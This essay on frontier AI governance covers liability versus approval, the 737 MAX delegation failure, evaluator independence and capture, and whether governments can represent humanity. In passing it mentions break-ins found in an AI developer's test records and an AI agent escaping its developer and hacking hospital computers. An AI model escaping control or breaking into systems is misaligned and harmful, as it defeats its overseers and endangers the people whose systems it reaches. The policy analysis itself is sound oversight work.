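Constantin notes that from 9 December the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will have to prove a defect but not negligence. Sacks might welcome this, but Europe has adopted it alongside its AI Act, not instead of it. Amodei also wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz quotes him denying that liability alone is enough. Combining them is better for frontier AI because liability can deal with the many harms that companies can afford to pay for, and approval can be limited to the few that are too large for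 them to cover.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The aviation model has failed badly at least once. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work on the FAA's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised them.

The new aircraft had larger engines, which could push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software that automatically pushed the nose back down, but the software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing later made the software more powerful and let it act at lower speeds. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people aboard.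 On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and that crash killed 157 people.

Competition played a part. Boeing was trying to catch up with a rival Airbus model and had promised Southwest $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In an internal survey, about four in ten of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. After an investigation, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's secrecy and mistaken engineering assumptions, but also found the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient.

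The FAA also reacted slowly. After the first crash, it predicted about 15 more fatal ones over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, yet it let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on a solution. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later.

The case is a weak argument against approval in general. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. When Congress reformed the system in December 2020, it kept delegation. It also required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems, gave the FAA a say over who acts on its behalf, and prohibited managers from interfering with those people.

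Amodei's plan could also delegate testing to private organisations. The 737 MAX case is a reason to ask who pays those evaluators, who can see their findings and who can punish a company that ignores them.

### Who pays, who sees and who punishes

How evaluators are paid can greatly affect what they report, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking one air standard when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less. Testing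 an AI model requires more judgement than measuring pollution, which gives a biased evaluator more room to please a client.

METR's terms of access at Anthropic improved within weeks. For the October review, METR saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it did not redact anything. For the November review, METR had much more data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. That is a sensible compromise between trade secrets and public knowledge, but Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily and could offer worse terms next time.

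The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks evaluators are useless without the threat of punishment. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that and sits among its staff will eventually apply to join them. He predicts a relationship like the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from it.

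*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the same case against METR itself. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

METR's record suggests that Karpf and Gyges go too far in dismissing evaluators without legal powers. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records for break-ins and found three. It discovered a fourth only while assembling records to give to METR, and then widened its search to 481 million records. METR also published embarrassing conclusions about Anthropic shortly before the company sold shares to the public. An evaluator that can't impose penalties can therefore still influence a company that wants to look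 responsible. But Karpf is right about companies that don't care about looking responsible, or that stop caring when they fall behind, and binding rules matter most for those companies.

### Protections against capture

Companies can weaken a rule, leading companies can use it against newcomers, and officials can use it to punish a company they dislike. Most safeguards deal with one of these problems better than the others.

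Making officials publish the reasons for their decisions works against all three, because favouritism is hard to hide when outsiders can compare how officials treated two similar models. Officials couldn't publish everything, since details of a test for biological weapons might help somebody build a weapon. They could still name the danger, the standard the model failed and the kind of evidence, and give the rest to a court and a congressional committee. The FAA's failure over the 737 MAX suggests that approvals need published reasons as much as refusals do. A company will usually complain about a refusal, but nobody inside the process has much reason to complain about an approval that was too easy.

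Narrow powers give officials fewer excuses to interfere. Amodei's June plan limits the veto to four dangers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential Anthropic draft that leaked in October. Under the draft, officials could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A threshold this high would make it hard for officials to block a chatbot for its politics. It would also exclude events like the Hugging Face break-in, so incident reports and liability would have to cover those.

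A narrow federal law can also be a way to weaken stricter state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the leaked draft was not clearly better than no law because it would have overridden so much state legislation. The federal minimum that Amodei proposed a month later would largely avoid this. When checking a bill for capture, it therefore helps to read its pre-emption clause before its safety standards.

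**Judicial review** protects companies better than it protects the public. Judge Lin suspended most of the government's measures against Anthropic within weeks, but her final ruling took six months, and the Commerce Department withdrew its June order before any court had decided whether it was lawful. A law on frontier AI could require a hearing within days. But if officials approve a dangerous model, there may be nobody who can sue, because American courts usually require a plaintiff to show a specific injury. Some environmental laws let citizens sue an agency that neglects its duties, and Congress could do the same for AI.

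Public-interest participants can represent people who individually have too little at stake to hire a lobbyist. Many American states pay an advocate to argue for consumers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. Secrecy makes this harder for AI, but advocates can be given security clearances. The court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance used to hear only from the government, and since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers with clearances to argue the other side. A similar advocate could see an AI model's classified test results and challenge a lenient decision. The advocate would need a secure budget, since a token participant with no staff would make a captured process look fair.

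**Limits on moving between regulator and industry** address Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to be hired. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. For an evaluator earning $80,000 with an offer of $400,000, a one-year ban would cost $320,000 in lost pay, and many good candidates would turn down the evaluator job. Higher pay would make a ban easier to accept. If four developers each spent $20 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $80 million, enough to pay 200 evaluators $400,000 each. A ban is also less important for evaluators who want to return to universities or other public work.

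Having several competing evaluators makes it less likely that all of them will miss the same danger, and one can expose another's carelessness. China's quick grounding of the 737 MAX put pressure on the FAA in this way. But competition does harm if developers choose their own evaluator, because the most lenient one will get the most work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and many of the highest ratings proved worthless. The Gujarat experiment suggests assigning evaluators at random, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their tests.

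Expiry dates would force Congress to reconsider rules that had become useless or had come to protect established companies, as the Civil Aeronautics Board's rules had long before 1978. Expiry dates are less suitable for basic safety duties. A company that wants to weaken a permanent law must persuade Congress to change it, but if the law is about to expire, the company only has to prevent a vote to renew it. Expiry dates make more sense for particular thresholds and for orders that block a model. An order might lapse after 60 days unless officials publish fresh reasons for it, while the duty to test would remain until Congress repealed it.

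## Whether a government can represent universal human interests

Safeguards against capture would help a government serve its own public, but a frontier model can harm people anywhere. About 96% of humanity lives outside the United States, and some of the people a model affects may not have been born yet. A government could represent all these people only if they shared some interests and the government had a reason to act on those interests.

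### Interests that everyone shares

Universal human interests are those that all people share, whatever their country or generation. The best candidates are survival, freedom from catastrophe and freedom from domination by a power that can treat people however it likes. People need these things to pursue almost any other aim. Even rival governments sometimes recognise such shared interests. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though ChinaTechNews' *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) calls the result meagre and nonbinding.

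Some people want to dominate others, but even they have an interest in not living under somebody else's dictatorship. A more serious objection is that people who share an interest may still disagree about what to give up for it. Suppose a two-year delay in AI research would lower everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but would also postpone a cure for a disease. A healthy 20-year-old gains from the delay. A patient who has a 30% chance of dying of the disease in those two years loses far more than they gain. Both want to survive, but they have good reason to vote differently. A shared interest in survival is therefore a much stronger argument for precautions that require little sacrifice, such as guarding model weights, than for any particular pace of research.

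People disagree more deeply about how to share the wealth that AI creates and which values it should follow. In the Moral Machine experiment, Awad and colleagues (2018) collected almost 40 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Most people everywhere preferred to save the larger group, but the preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in many Asian countries. The participants were online volunteers, so they may not be typical of their countries. Still, a government choosing an AI system's values would have to take sides on differences like these.

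Americans show a similar pattern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on this and on protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries, so competing with China is one of the contested goals.

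### Four tests of representation

A government can serve people who never chose it, and it can fail people who did. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, separated several meanings of the word that explain how this is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the standard that goes with each. Four of them are useful here:

- **Authorisation.** People give the representative the right to act for them, usually in an election.
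- **Accountability.** They can remove or punish the representative, or at least demand an explanation.
- **Likeness.** The representative resembles them or shares their experiences.
- **Acting for others.** The representative's decisions serve their interests.

Authorisation from voters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to act in people's interests, since an elected president may ignore a pandemic and a dictator may stop one.

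The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke thought that a representative should serve people's interests more than their opinions. In Pitkin's account, interest for Burke has "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality", so a wise representative can discover it without asking anyone. This is plausible for survival, since a regulator in Washington can know without polling Brazilians that they do not want to die in an engineered epidemic. It is much less plausible for goods that people disagree about, because representing people on those questions largely means representing their opinions. Even where survival is at stake, acting for others is less dependable without accountability, because a representative whom nobody can dismiss may accept too much risk on their behalf.

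### Foreigners and future people

Foreigners cannot authorise the American government or vote it out. The political philosopher Robert Goodin thinks this is unfair to those its decisions affect. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) argues that people vote together with their neighbours because neighbours affect one another often, deeply and in many ways, so they need to make some decisions jointly. Distance used to be a good guide to who affects whom, but a government can now affect people on another continent as much as it affects its own citizens. If so, the reason for giving neighbours a vote is also a reason for giving distant people one.

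A law can affect people without binding them. Goodin's example is a fishing quota, which binds only a country's own fishermen but changes the catch for everyone who fishes the same waters. The Commerce Department's June order also bound only Anthropic but cut off customers worldwide. Laws can also bind people who had no vote on them, as the EU's AI Act does when an American developer sells in Europe. Fung and Gray (2024), in their introduction to *Empowering Affected Interests*, give the example of geo-engineering, a deliberate change to the climate that may harm foreigners who have no democratic way to object.

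The principle that everyone affected should have a say is hard to apply, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. For example, a dangerous model might kill people in Lagos if Congress did not require a test, but if a required test kept the model off the market, they might never know they had been in danger. Goodin (2007) concluded in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that the principle has to cover anyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would mean giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

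Goodin accepted that this was impossible and suggested instead an international law requiring countries to compensate outsiders they harm. His 2024 proposal would add a tier of government for matters that cross borders, give each person one vote in it, and leave local questions to local voters. Americans would have about 4% of the votes. Chinese citizens would have about 17%, but they cannot freely choose their national leaders, so their votes might reflect the Communist Party's wishes more than their own.

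American politics is far from either idea. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of AI safety with Chinese researchers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked him for inviting foreigners to "tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to ChinaTechNews. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, answers the charge that global democracy is unrealistic by pointing out that within countries, too, votes for everyone came late, after limits on arbitrary rule and ways to hold rulers accountable. By analogy, foreigners might first get prompt warnings of AI accidents, published reasons for approving a model, and an advocate who could argue their case before the regulator.

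Future people cannot have even these rights unless somebody else exercises them on their behalf. At about 130 million births a year, almost four billion people will be born over the next 30 years, and none of them can authorise or punish anyone today. Leaving them out probably biases decisions towards speed, because a year's delay in useful AI would make little difference to people born in 2060, whereas a catastrophe might leave them with nothing.

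Some countries have appointed officials to speak for future generations, but these posts last only as long as current voters and legislators allow. Israel's parliament created a commissioner in 2001 who could comment on bills, but let the post lapse after one five-year term. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who can review and recommend changes to public bodies' decisions but cannot block them.

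### Why one country might refuse a rule that helps everyone

Suppose a safety rule would prevent 100 units of harm, spread evenly over humanity, but one country would lose 10 units through lower income and slower progress. The country has 4% of the world's people, so its citizens would avoid 4 units of harm and lose 10. A government that counts only its own citizens would reject the rule, even though humanity would gain 90 units overall. It would reject any rule with the same loss that prevented less than 250 units of harm, although the world would benefit from any that prevented more than 10.

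This is the same negative externality as before, but created by a country instead of a company. The government in the example could refuse even if it were neither corrupt nor captured and passed all four tests of representation for its own citizens, so better democracy at home would not by itself solve the problem.

The result depends on several assumptions, and fairly small changes reverse it:

| Assumption | Gain the country counts | Cost | Net result |
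|---|---|---|---|
| Harm falls evenly and only citizens count | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| 15% of the harm falls on the country | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| Voters value a foreigner's loss at a tenth of a citizen's | 13.6 | 10 | +3.6 |
| Two other countries adopt the same rule | 12 | 10 | +2 |

**The United States may bear a large share of the harm from AI.** It produces about a quarter of the world's economic output, so it could suffer about a quarter of the damage from an AI attack on banks or power grids. Deaths from a pandemic would be spread more evenly across the world. A US government acting in its own interest may therefore be more willing to adopt strict rules on hacking than equally valuable rules on biological weapons.

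Voters also care about people abroad. In the example, they would accept the rule if they valued a foreigner's loss at just over one-sixteenth of a citizen's. Since 2003, American taxpayers have paid for an HIV programme that the State Department credits with saving about 25 million lives, mostly in Africa. But the Trump administration cut foreign aid steeply in 2025, so foreigners cannot rely on voters' concern.

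Reciprocity changes the calculation because each country also benefits from the others' restraint. If three countries adopt the rule and each prevents 100 units of harm, the 4% country avoids 12 units and gives up 10. It would do better by leaving the agreement while the other two kept to it, because it would then avoid 8 units and give up nothing. The agreement therefore needs a way to detect and punish cheating. On these figures, an agreement between the United States and China alone would leave Americans 2 units worse off and the Chinese 24 units better off, so China could offer the United States something in return.

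Goodin's idea of compensation would most directly reverse the country's refusal. If the country had to pay foreigners for the 96 units of harm they suffered, it would bear all 100 units from refusing the rule instead of 4. But compensation between countries has the same weakness as liability for companies. No country could pay for a worldwide catastrophe, and no court can force a great power to pay.

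### Whether governments represent their own citizens

In the example, the government at least does what its own citizens want. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page challenged this assumption in a 2014 study of 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups and industries, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

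Gilens and Page found that, with other groups' views held constant, a proposal had an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it and a 45% chance if four in five did. The chance stayed at around 30% regardless of how many middle-income people supported it. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

Critics replied that the two income groups seldom want different things. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that the groups agreed on more than 90% of issues and that the rich won only slightly more often on the rest, according to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016). Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) found that policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed the middle class.

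Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, answered that a democracy is weak if people get what they want only because richer people want it too. In Pitkin's terms, the government may be acting for them but is not accountable to them, and they would lose if their interests diverged from those of richer people.

More recent criticism concerns the statistics. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) argued that Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income Americans. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) found Simpson's paradox in Gilens's earlier research, which looked only at policies on which the income groups disagreed. In this paradox, a trend that appears within each of two groups disappears when the groups are combined.

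Suppose that, among policies the rich like more than the poor do, 30% pass when a fifth of poor people support them and 40% pass when two-fifths do. Among policies the poor like more, 25% pass when three-fifths of poor people support them and 35% pass when four-fifths do. In both groups, support from another fifth of poor people raises the chance of passing by 10 points. But in order of support from the poor, the four pass rates are 30%, 40%, 25% and 35%, and a straight line fitted to them is flat. An analyst who looked only at that line would conclude that politicians ignore the poor.

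When Enns corrected for this, the poor seemed to have about as much influence as the affluent. But his simulations showed that the same result could appear even if politicians listened to only one group. The groups' opinions are too similar to tell from these data whom politicians follow. Enns also found that the opinion of the public as a whole predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups did.

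The data also contain nothing about the very rich. Enns points out that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the article with Enns in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires …"?* (2026). He doubted that the correction changes the political conclusion much, because influence surely rises steeply within the richest tenth. Enns agreed that it probably does. This research cannot measure the influence of people as rich as the investors who gave $25 million each to an AI super PAC.

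### What Americans want from AI policy

Frontier AI is a natural test of whether the government follows public opinion, because the public's general view is unusually clear. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, report that 76% of 2,980 Americans surveyed in October thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. That included 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day. The figures vary with the question:

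| Poll, autumn 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| University of Southern California | 76% say the government does too little to regulate AI |
| Navigator Research | 66% want more regulation and 12% want less |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | 74% of voters want a bipartisan agency to regulate AI |
| AP-NORC | 64% say AI is developing too fast and 8% say too slowly |

Navigator Research, which published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a progressive polling project that advises politicians on their messages, so it has an interest in the result. But it found less support for regulation than the university did. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), which gives the Harvard figure, describes a similar majority. Pollsters with different interests have therefore reached much the same conclusion.

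The federal government's general measures on frontier AI are still voluntary. Labow reports that only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI.

The gap between public opinion and policy is weaker evidence of regulatory capture than it looks. Gilens and Page found that even proposals that 80% of the public supported succeeded only about 43% of the time, because the American system makes any new law difficult to pass. People who want "more regulation" may also oppose a particular bill, or change their minds on hearing that it could help China. Navigator Research found that people rank AI below inflation and the economy, so a politician who ignores their views on AI may not lose their votes.

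The public has also got some of what it wanted. The Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws, three states passed laws of their own, and voters have since elected a Congress whose leaders promise to act. Elections seem to be working, but slowly, and the slowness is a serious weakness only if AI is advancing as fast as Amodei says.

Many Americans in these polls also distrusted the government. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 59% did not trust the national government at all to serve society's interest in the development of data centres, and 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do so. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts from outside both government and the industry to regulate AI. A regulator with the independent evaluators, secure budget and published reasons described earlier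 would come closer to what the public wants than direct control by a president.

### Companies, a coalition and the United Nations

If governments represent humanity badly, somebody else might do better. The candidates include companies with a public mission, a coalition of democracies that Amodei has proposed, the United Nations, and an agreement that Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to make. Each meets some of the four tests:

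| Body | Who authorises it | Who can hold it to account | Whom it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | American voters | Voters, courts and Congress | Americans |
| Anthropic | Its founders and trustees | Courts, customers and regulators | A small group of insiders |
| Coalition of democracies | The members' voters | The members' voters | A minority of humanity |
| UN panel and dialogue | Governments, with one vote each | Governments, weakly | Most of the world |
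| Manchester Compact | G20 governments, if they sign | Not yet settled | Most of humanity, through governments |

Anthropic has an unusual structure meant to make it serve more than its investors. Amodei describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body designed to hold the company to its mission. Fortune reported in October 2026, based on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, that the trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. But the seven co-founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be changed.

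This structure makes it harder for impatient shareholders to rush Anthropic, but it also leaves nobody outside a small circle able to force the company to be careful. The encyclopedia describes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's distinction between controlling a representative with penalties and choosing one who already wants the right things. Anthropic asks the public to rely on the good intentions of founders and trustees whom the public did not choose. Customers can leave and courts can impose damages, but a person in Lagos who has never used Claude has no influence over the company. Amodei himself writes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI, and that each needs checks on its power. The danger that someone could use AI to seize power supports his view.

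Under Amodei's plan, **a coalition of democracies** would coordinate safety rules, share chips and spread AI's benefits among its members. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join.

At first the coalition of democracies would represent a minority of the world's people. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimated that 72% of people lived under autocratic governments in 2024. It counts India's government as autocratic, and if India joined, the coalition would represent nearly half of humanity. Even 28% would be enough to change the earlier calculation, because the members would together avoid 28 units of harm by giving up 10.

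Outsiders might reasonably fear the coalition, though, because its members would deny chips to adversaries and build AI-powered drones together. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He means this as a reason for democracies to lead, but people in excluded countries would be on the weaker side, and they also have an interest in freedom from domination. The coalition could answer this fear by sharing safety methods and medical advances with everyone, and by promising not to use its lead for conquest. The supply rules also need a justification that does not depend on Anthropic's word, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

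The United Nations comes closest to including everyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The panel has 40 experts who serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel assesses evidence and publishes reports but does not recommend policies, and the dialogue cannot bind anyone.

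The UN also represents governments more than people. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The Security Council, which discussed AI in September 2026, can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. A shared scientific account of the dangers would still be useful, since governments that disagree about the facts will find it harder to agree on limits. China has also proposed its own institutions, including a 29-country body based in Shanghai.

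Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a smaller effort on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The first three concern interests that nearly everyone shares, so countries are more likely to agree on them than on values or wealth.

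The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it covers nearly all frontier development, but it works by consensus, which lets either country weaken the text. Britain would give up relatively little, because the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, and it would gain influence for its own testing institute. Burnham's proposal could still be a first step of the kind Goodin describes, but only if signatories do more than endorse human control. For example, they could promise to report an escaped AI agent to every affected country within 72 hours. After the next accident, other governments could check whether that promise was kept.

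### A government's duty to its own people

Many people think a government should not represent humanity. Trump applied this view to AI at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, when he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" it, as ChinaTechNews reports. In his first speech there, in 2017, he told other leaders that they, like him, should always put their own countries first.

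There is a serious argument that a government should put its own citizens first. American voters choose the president, pay for the government and can vote it out. A president who sacrificed their interests for foreigners would be breaking the terms on which they gave him power. People in other countries have their own governments to look after them. A body that claimed to act for all humanity might also answer to nobody in practice, and could become the kind of power that people have an interest in avoiding.

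Goodin took up this view in a 1988 essay on what is special about fellow citizens. He compared governments to lifeguards who each watch one stretch of beach. Giving each lifeguard an area makes everyone safer, but the purpose is to protect all swimmers. If a swimmer's own lifeguard cannot reach them, the other lifeguards still have some responsibility to help. Kenya's government cannot test an unreleased American model or order its developer to fix it, so on this view Kenyans have some claim on the US government, which can.

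A duty to put citizens first is also easier to defend when a government is handing out benefits than when it is allowing harm. The United States may spend its taxes on American hospitals before foreign ones, but that does not entitle it to let a company poison a river that flows into Mexico. This distinction benefited Americans in 1941, when an international tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to farms in Washington State caused by fumes from a smelter in British Columbia.

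Trump does not consistently deny that people have claims beyond their own governments. Griffing (2026) reports in *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech* that, in the same speech, Trump attacked the UN's Human Rights Council for saying little about the persecution of Christians "all over the world". That complaint makes sense only if an international body should care about people whose own governments fail to protect them.

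Even a president who cares only about Americans needs other countries to be careful with AI, since an agent that escapes its developer's control in Hangzhou could break into a hospital's computers in Ohio. Export controls may slow Chinese developers, but they cannot force those developers to test their models or report accidents. That would require an agreement, which China is unlikely to sign unless it also restricts American developers.
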